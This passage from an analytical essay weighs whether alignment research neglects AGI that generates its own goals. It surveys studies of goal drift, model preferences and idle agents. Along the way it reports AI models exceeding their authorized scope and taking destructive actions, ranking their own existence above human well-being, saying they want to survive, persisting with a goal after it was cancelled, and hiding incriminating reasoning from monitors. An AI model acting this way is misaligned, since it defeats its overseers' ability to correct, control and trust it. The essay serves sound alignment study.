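It is difficult to test a claim about what someone thinks in a few seconds, and people may avoid these problems for other reasons. One commenter pointed to the history of MIRI, a research institute that pioneered the mathematical study of idealised agents. When MIRI more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. They would have avoided the problem because of what experts had told them, not because they flinched from it. Another commenter pointed to funding, since funders have no way to tell who deserves support if good work on hard problems produces nothing that outsiders can understand for years.

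A later reviewer of *The Field of AI Alignment* wrote that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation by tractability. The three-factor formula shows why. If an easier problem has half the importance of a hard one but ten times the tractability, and equally many people work on each, an extra person does five times as much good on the easier problem. But the formula assumes that solving a tenth of a problem brings a tenth of the benefit. If the hard problem is a bottleneck, solving the easier one may save nobody until someone has also solved the hard one. So the dispute is largely about whether partial solutions do any good, and Wentworth's opponents can accept nearly everything he says about incentives and still disagree with him on this.

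There is also a case for starting where feedback is available. One commenter argued that theorists have no reliable way to tell whether their work is leading to something useful or is just elegant mathematics. People are bad at long chains of abstract reasoning and need to check them against reality. Someone who experiments on current models may learn within weeks that an idea is wrong, and can then extend the ideas that hold up to harder cases, which is how much of science has advanced.

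Carol's difficulty is a good reply to this, because a system that tampers with its sensors destroys the feedback that experimenters rely on. Experiments on models that don't tamper with their sensors can't show directly what would work on one that does. Working outward from easy cases also takes time, and there may not be enough if AGI arrives soon. Still, I think neither side has shown that the other's approach can't succeed.

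Wentworth's point about selection helps check blind-spot claims even if he is wrong about which problems are bottlenecks. He allows that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. If money and people follow visible progress, the amount of work on a problem is poor evidence of how important researchers consider it. Neither the claimant nor a critic can then assume from a shortage of work that they know whether the field had good reasons to leave the problem alone.

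Someone could test part of the argument by taking everyone who joined a research training programme in a particular year and recording which problem each person began with, how important they thought it was, and what they were working on two years later. If Wentworth is right, people who started on hard problems should have left them while still considering them important more often than people who started on easier ones. If they left because they had come to think the problems mattered less, a critic would need to argue with that judgement.

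### Known gaps that institutions leave unfilled

Sometimes researchers know about a gap and could fill it, but funders have no reason to pay for the work. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that goes unfunded, unfinished or ignored even though campaigners or other civil-society groups often consider it worth doing.

The sociologist Gross distinguishes three kinds of ignorance. Nescience is ignorance that nobody is aware of. Nonknowledge is something people know they don't know and think worth finding out. Negative knowledge is something they know they don't know but consider dangerous or not worth finding out. An absence claim is a claim that the field is nescient about a problem. Undone science is usually nonknowledge to the campaigners and may be negative knowledge to the researchers, so the two groups can agree that a gap exists but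 disagree about whether anyone should fill it.

One of their cases is a dispute over chlorine. In the early 1990s, Greenpeace and an official US–Canadian advisory body argued that governments should treat chlorinated industrial chemicals as a class and presume them dangerous. Regulators instead restricted individual chemicals once research had shown they did harm. Industry had put decades of research into chlorine chemistry and much less into alternatives. An outsider who found few papers on the alternatives might have concluded that chemists had tried them and found them unpromising, when much of the gap came from how research had been funded.

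The same dispute shows that a call for more research can be a mistake. The campaigners argued that nobody could test all the chlorinated substances and by-products, which numbered in the tens of thousands, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science". Asking for more tests of individual chemicals also lent support to the system that the campaigners wanted to replace. Someone who claims that self-generated goals are under-researched could make a similar mistake by asking researchers to test a system for each goal it might invent, since there is no end to such goals. It would be better to ask for work on the process that produces them.

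Controversy, as well as lack of money, can keep research undone. In another of the cases, interviewers asked 41 researchers at prestigious US universities about work they had avoided because it was taboo or politically sensitive. Formal rules explained some of this avoidance, but more often researchers had seen activists or others attack a colleague and decided to stay away from the topic. Some alcohol researchers wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but considered the subject too controversial because so many people believe abstinence is the only treatment.

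Decisions like these leave almost no trace, because there is no rejection letter when a researcher doesn't apply for a grant. Private interviews are probably the only way to find them. The interviewers chose their fields to find a range of experiences, so we can't tell how common such decisions are. Frickel and colleagues also leave open whether their four cases, three of which concern health and the environment, apply to other sciences.

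Research on hidden capabilities in AI models is a possible example closer to alignment. Sixteen experts in the IAPS survey rated this area, more than rated any other, and they considered it both important and tractable. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company may benefit from understating what its model can do if a more capable model would face stricter rules. Companies may therefore invest too little in finding hidden capabilities, although Anthropic has published some work on it.

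Outside funding can fill a gap of this kind and help show what caused it. For example, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy ran a $40 million funding round that closed in April 2025 and asked for proposals in 21 areas, including whether models can hide dangerous behaviour. If a call like this brings in many good proposals and the projects produce results, the main obstacle was probably money. If few people apply, or the funded projects make little progress, the problem is more likely to be hard or to need skills that few researchers have.

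## A full test: has the field overlooked AGI that generates its own goals?

Suppose someone makes the claim in October 2026 and accepts the template filled in earlier. The absence claim is the easiest form to settle, because one qualifying work would refute it.

### Has anyone described it?

The oldest candidate, Omohundro's 2008 account of AI "drives", does not cover AGI that generates its own goals. Besides self-protection, Omohundro wrote about self-improvement, which *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* describes as advanced systems redesigning themselves to make better use of their resources. Such a system might rewrite nearly all of its own code, but it would do so to pursue the goal it already has.

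In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system with an objective of its own. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that an AGI trained like today's most capable models could learn goals that conflict with human interests and pursue them in situations unlike its training. In both accounts, the system pursues a goal for its own sake that nobody gave it, but the goal still comes from training.

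In *The technical alignment problem*, part of his 2022 series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes suggests that designers might build in innate drives that reward something other than what they ultimately want, such as satisfying the AGI's own curiosity. A curious AGI would choose for itself what to investigate, and its designers might dislike the choice. But each choice serves a drive that people supplied, as with the robot that stacks blocks, so this example is also close to AGI that generates its own goals but doesn't qualify.

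A closer match is "intrinsification", a term that Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, take from a 2023 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. It means that something an AI system first pursued only as a means, such as money or power, becomes a lasting goal in its own right and displaces the original one. For example, an agent might start earning money to pay for a research project, then keep earning after its users cancel the project because it now pursues money for its own sake, though nobody told it to. This meets the third condition if the switch happens while the agent is running, through reasoning or something comparable, but not if further training causes it.

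Two later works come even closer. Seth Herd says that Lucassen and colleagues' 2024 study of how models move between subgoals and parent goals investigates the same concern as his own later post. In Shah and colleagues' 2025 account of goal drift, a model's goals change because its reasoning improves the concepts those goals depend on. This account probably meets all three conditions, although the model never examines its own goals.

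Herd's post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, removes most of the remaining doubt. It describes the agent that assembles product reviews and ends up asking why it follows users' requests. Herd gives several reasons to expect an agent to ask this. Developers train agents to work out what a subgoal is for, and no sharp line separates subgoals from higher goals. An agent's highest goals are also only implicit in its weights, and an agent that misunderstands its goals is less likely to achieve them. With even a little long-term memory, the agent could then remember its conclusions.

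Some of the conclusions on Herd's list wouldn't count. An agent might realise that it may never achieve its current goal if it lets that goal change, and so commit itself permanently to the research report it is writing. It would carry on after its user cancelled the report, but the user gave it that goal. Another agent on the list concludes that it can supply goals without humans. If it then chose something to pursue for its own sake, that goal would meet all three conditions.

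The claimant's best reply relies on the word "discover" in the post's title. If reasoning only reveals a goal that training had already put there, the goal fails the third condition. This is a fair reading of some of Herd's examples. But the agent that supplies its own goals was following its users' requests until it reasoned about them, and that reasoning changed its behaviour. If any influence from training disqualifies a goal, no trained system could ever have a self-generated one, and the absence claim would be about something impossible.

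The absence claim is false, with about 95 percent confidence. To overturn this, someone would have to show both that Herd's agents had all their eventual goals before they started reasoning and that neither goal drift nor intrinsification counts as an AGI generating its own goals.

For a claim made in 2022, the confidence would be lower, perhaps 70 percent, because the closest matches came later. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) write that researchers have "long speculated" about AIs forming goals that nobody programmed, citing work from 2021 to 2023. But speculation that doesn't explain how the goals arise would not meet the definition. A better lead for that period is Herd's 2018 chapter, *Goal changes in intelligent agents*, which he says touched on how an agent might settle its priorities and protect them from change.

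### Obvious to some, strange to others

One comment under Herd's post began, "Glad to see someone talking about this." The commenter expected AIs to reflect on their goals eventually and had never heard of any mechanism that would prevent it. Herd replied that the post had been hard to write because it seemed obvious to him that anything worth calling an AGI would reason about its goals a lot. But when he showed a draft to colleagues with plenty of expertise, they found the idea unintuitive, for several reasons.

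A claimant could quote the commenter's relief as evidence of a blind spot, and a critic could quote Herd's surprise that the point needed making. The colleagues' reaction is more informative than either. Specialists would not have disagreed with the idea in so many ways if it were common knowledge, so it was worth writing up. Herd also wrote that his concerns "aren't remotely new" and explained the lack of experiments by saying that until recently models could not reflect on themselves coherently. That explanation fits the row for problems that researchers consider premature in the earlier table of causes.

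Another commenter thought the danger unlikely and distinguished reasoning about a goal from changing it as a result. People can ask why they get thirsty, and may even wish they didn't, but they get thirsty anyway. Developers have put an enormous amount of training into making models follow instructions, so a model may be just as unable to reason its way out of following them. Herd answered that hunger strikers still feel hungry but don't act on it, and that some have died for goals they adopted by reasoning.

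Neither analogy settles how a language model would behave. The exchange is still evidence that the field has noticed the problem, because both people understand it and disagree about how likely it is.

### Where each account says the goal comes from

The framing claim is that alignment researchers discuss wrong goals but leave out how a system could reason its way to a new goal. The works discussed so far describe five sources of wrong goals.

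| Source of the goal | Works that describe it | What separates it from a self-generated goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mislearned in training | Hubinger and colleagues; Ngo and colleagues | The system doesn't reach it while running |
| Adopted as a means | Omohundro; Bostrom | It serves another goal |
| A means that becomes an end | Hendrycks and colleagues, as Arike and colleagues summarise them | Possibly nothing, depending on how the switch happens |
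| Reached by reflection | Herd; in part Lucassen and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues | Nothing, in the clearest cases |
| Built in as open-ended goal-setting | Byrnes | It usually serves a drive that designers supplied |

The first row has by far the most work behind it, including the 29 agendas that the Shallow Review tagged for misgeneralized goals. A work's wording can make it seem to belong in another row. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing groups of AI systems, has a section whose evidence is about preferences that become more coherent as models grow. The section's heading starts with "Spontaneous Goal Emergence", which sounds like the running example, but continues with "From Training Signals to Coherent Preferences". One of the section's arguments would also apply to a self-generated goal. If a model can give compliant explanations while optimizing for something else,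 an audit that relies on those explanations will miss the problem.

Even the best-covered source, the one in the first row, attracts claims that the field has missed something. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that trained models cannot be expected to satisfy their specified objective exactly, because errors of approximation, estimation and optimization guarantee some deviation. They grant that researchers acknowledge such deviations but say that the implications "are overlooked", which is a framing claim.

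### Engineers who want agents to set their own goals

The last row of the table looks very different outside alignment. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) traces a line of work back to 1991, when Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a system for curiosity. Later methods let agents generate goals, select among them and practise them. More recent work includes language-model agents such as Voyager, which explores Minecraft using a curriculum it generates for itself and saves the skills it learns as code. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), Nachkov and colleagues prompted an agent to propose its own tasks and keep notes in files, although they built task generation in as an explicit stage.

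Alignment researchers seem to draw little on work about curiosity-driven or goal-setting agents. The related-work sections of the papers by Mazeika et al. and Arike et al. don't mention such agents, and neither do those of four of the other teams whose experiments on preferences, drift and free time appear below. These six papers are not a random sample, and they are too few to replace a citation map. Even if six randomly chosen papers contained no mention, as many as 39 percent of such papers could still cite this work.

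Some work links the two fields. Byrnes treats curiosity as an alignment problem. Researchers at Amazon's AGI lab consulted Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Cédric Colas, two leading figures in the study of goal-setting agents, for *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026). That paper isn't mainly about danger, but its references would be a good place to look for work that connects the two literatures.

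Among the works here, only Byrnes discusses built-in goal-setting as a danger, so it has the least coverage. Reflection has more, including the mathematical work on reflective stability, but Herd found no experiment that tested it directly.

The claimant's best evidence for the framing claim is in a footnote to Herd's post. Earlier drafts gave more space to a psychological account, in which an agent moves from acting out of habit to deliberating about its goals. Herd decided that presenting the danger as misgeneralization would be "more useful for alignment researchers". If Herd had to describe reflection in terms of training errors to reach those researchers, the field's usual terms probably do make the shift from habit to deliberation harder to see.

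On the other side, Shah and colleagues include the step in a long document setting out Google DeepMind's approach. The AI Risk Repository's definition of misaligned goals doesn't require it, and the Singapore Consensus recommends measures that would work equally well against goals that come from training. The template's version of the claim requires that fewer than half of the surveys and textbooks from the past three years discuss the step. These few texts suggest that this version is probably true, with about 70 percent confidence. Finding the step explained in half of the recent texts on the main alignment courses' reading lists would show that it is wrong. A stronger version, that the field has no terms for the step, is false.

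### Experiments on what models prefer

The shortage claim needs evidence about how much work people do, and a good deal of recent research comes close to the problem. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders. They then modelled the value that a model places on each outcome as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives:

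```
P(model prefers x to y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )
```

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If two outcomes have means 1 apart and variances of 0.5 each, the formula predicts that the model will prefer the one with the higher mean Φ(1), or 84 percent, of the time. When the formula predicts a model's choices well, the choices fit a single ranking. The fit improved as models got larger, and the largest models preferred x to y, y to z and z to x in under 1 percent of the triples sampled. Some rankings placed the AI's own existence above human well-being.

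Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in AIs, but they describe these values as acquired during training, so the values fail the third condition for self-generated goals. The models also only had to answer "A" or "B", and their answers had no consequences.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. Offered a longer or shorter version of the same task, models picked the shorter one more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The researchers also let models write whatever they liked, and turned the results into "leisure" questions that would prompt similar writing. Nearly every model preferred these to real questions from Quora. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically over 600 points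 on the Elo scale used in chess, so models would choose the most popular kind over the least popular about 97 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain such preferences, since an AI company has no reason to want a model that avoids dull work. But they had no access to the models from before the final stages of training, so they couldn't tell when the preferences arose. A preference for one assigned task over another is also quite different from a goal that a model would pursue without being given a task.

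The best evidence against treating these preferences as goals comes from Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They measured the preferences of seven models and found coherent rankings. They then asked each model to write competition entries (essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations) and told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

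| What differed between the two prompts | How often judges chose the first version |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without an urgent call for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. Urging the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they could have done better. They also did worse when winning would fund something harmful. The researchers chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so training seems to have affected the writing more than the models' own rankings did.

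A claimant can reply that promises from an imaginary sponsor are a weak test, because the models may not have believed them, and that Wang and colleagues found strong preferences when the choice had a real consequence. But choosing the more pleasant of two tasks takes no sustained effort, whereas pursuing a goal usually does. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gives another reason for caution. It found that models' overall rankings of 50 outcomes stayed mostly stable across different jobs, such as writing a news article or a video script, but the amount of one outcome they would trade for another changed by large factors. A goal that a system holds for its own sake should not depend so much on which job it is doing.

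### Experiments on drifting goals

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents stick to the goals people give them. Each agent managed a simulated portfolio of stocks with instructions to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pressed it towards the other goal, without ever telling it to switch. The researchers scored the drift by comparing the share of its budget that an agent put into the right stocks with and without this pressure:

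```
drift = share without pressure − share under pressure
e.g.    0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20
```

When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift across four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for a profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for a low-emissions goal. A more forceful prompt reduced drift considerably. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) in the hardest setting.

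The researchers also looked for early signs of intrinsification. The agent had to pursue one goal temporarily, as a step towards its real one, and then switch back. All four models drifted more after spending longer on the temporary goal. This is the closest test here of whether a means becomes an end, but the researchers supplied both goals. They also found evidence that agents drifted partly by copying patterns from earlier in a long context, which involves no reasoning about what to want.

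Newer models do much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test and found that every model except the old GPT-4o-mini held to its goal for 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many of them continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently.

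In a further test, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal partway through. Two models, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, consistently failed to adopt the new goal. In a sense they met the first condition for self-generated goals, because they kept pursuing the old goal after the researchers had cancelled it. But people had given them that goal, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had overlooked the change or ignored it.

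*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a smaller example, in which an agent in a grid world learned of a key that opened nothing because the researchers had removed the door. The key still affected the agent's route. Like the agent that collected keys and neglected chests, it responded to something that is usually useful, and nothing suggests that it had decided to value keys.

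### Models with nothing to do

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, told six models that they had no task and could do what they wanted. Each model ran three times, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent passed itself a note for the next one.

In seven of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project. One agent, running on OpenAI's o3, outlined how ant colonies behave, invented an algorithm in which ants leave warnings as well as trails, wrote code for it and then looked for bugs. In four runs the agent experimented on its own thinking, and in the other seven it wrote philosophy about its own nature. All six runs of the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

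The ant project is a good test of the definition. The agent came up with it while running, and nobody had suggested ants. But under the system prompt, agents "must proactively choose what to explore", so setting goals was the assignment. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and the models' design. The experiment also didn't check the first condition in the obvious way, by having someone tell an agent to stop. It would be much more worrying if an operator cancelled the project in cycle five and the agent secretly continued it.

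Wang and colleagues also gave their models free time. The models wrote 400 essays on any subject they liked. A labelling model classed 336 of them as contemplative, and memory was the most common topic. The models' choices varied more when they had access to a computer and the web. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. These sessions ended after ten turns, so they show what models start doing but not whether they would insist on continuing.

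None of this tests Herd's scenario. He proposed getting a model to reason about its goals at length, perhaps with a second model asking it awkward questions, and then measuring whether its statements and behaviour change. The studies that Menon, Wang, and Zhou and Ackerman have published since his post don't include such an experiment.

Herd did collect anecdotes. In early 2025, some users' conversations with GPT-4o led it to say that it was conscious and wanted to survive, and a LessWrong moderator reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by this or similar episodes. Herd also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals. The model could follow all his arguments but needed a lot of prodding to go into depth. At one point it came up with the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals. Herd doesn't treat these cases as data, and a model that says it wants to survive may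 be playing a part its user suggested.

### What AI companies test

System cards could reveal work that is missing from academic papers. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for Claude 4, Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.6 report which tasks the models choose, but only along five dimensions, such as difficulty and urgency. Anthropic (2026) says the Opus 4.6 card also covers sabotage, reward hacking and model welfare, among many other subjects.

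Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment". So the company has asked whether the model has bad goals, which would include any it generated itself. But in Herd's scenario the agent starts out well behaved and changes only after long use, with a memory that preserves its conclusions. A test before release could correctly find no such goal and still miss the danger.

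Other tests concern what a model will do for a goal that someone assigned. OpenAI built one after the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions "in service of a user's goals". These are serious problems, but in both cases the model chose only how to pursue a goal that a user had set.

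OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools in external deployment. This monitoring could catch a self-generated goal once the model acted on it. Catching the goal earlier would depend on reading the model's reasoning. But OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

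Good test results can also mislead. Claude Opus 5 did better on alignment and welfare tests than any other recent model, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5: Model Welfare*, suspects that it is mainly the best at taking tests. It is useful to check whether any card, including those for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, describes a test in which evaluators cancel a model's task, or give it none, and then check what it goes on pursuing. Such a test would count against the shortage claim.

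### Is that too little work?

The template sets the threshold at six full-time researchers in the year before the claim. The studies by Menon, by Wang and by Zhou and Ackerman all fall within that year and have 13 authors between them. If each author spent three months on the work, that would be:

```
13 × 0.25 = 3.25 full-time researchers
```

All of that time went to neighbouring problems. For the total to reach six, 24 people would each have had to spend three months on self-generated goals as defined. Herd works on the subject, and a wider search would surely find others, including some who study reflective stability. For comparison, the Shallow Review's guess for iterative alignment was more than 500 people.

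A critic could object that the definition is too narrow, and that research on preferences and drift would also help against self-generated goals. If that work counts in full, the field has probably met the low threshold of six researchers. The claimant's best reply is that these experiments start from a goal that people supplied or that training produced, so they could all succeed without anyone learning what happens when a model reasons about its goals. This reply is reasonable because the claimant specified the problem before anyone counted. The claimant also has some support from inside the field, where Wang and colleagues write that "immense effort" goes into measuring what models can do and comparatively little into what they prefer.

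By the template's measure, the shortage claim is probably true (about 75 percent confidence). The main reason for doubt is that AI companies may have people working on the problem who haven't published. If one company had a team of six on it, the verdict would be wrong.

Confidence is nearer 60 percent on the separate question of whether the problem deserves six people. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that current models don't work harder for what they say they prefer, and the argument about thirst gives some reason to think that instruction-following will survive reflection. But newer agents keep to a goal much longer than older ones did, so a bad goal that one of them reached by reasoning might last. Herd's proposed experiment would be a good way to find out more, and a first version need not cost much, since Wang and colleagues paid about $800 to run all 20 of their models. If a thousand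 long sessions of reasoning about goals produced no new goal that lasted after the task was cancelled, the case for more researchers would be weaker, at least for current models. If they produced a few clear cases and another team replicated them, six people would seem far too few.
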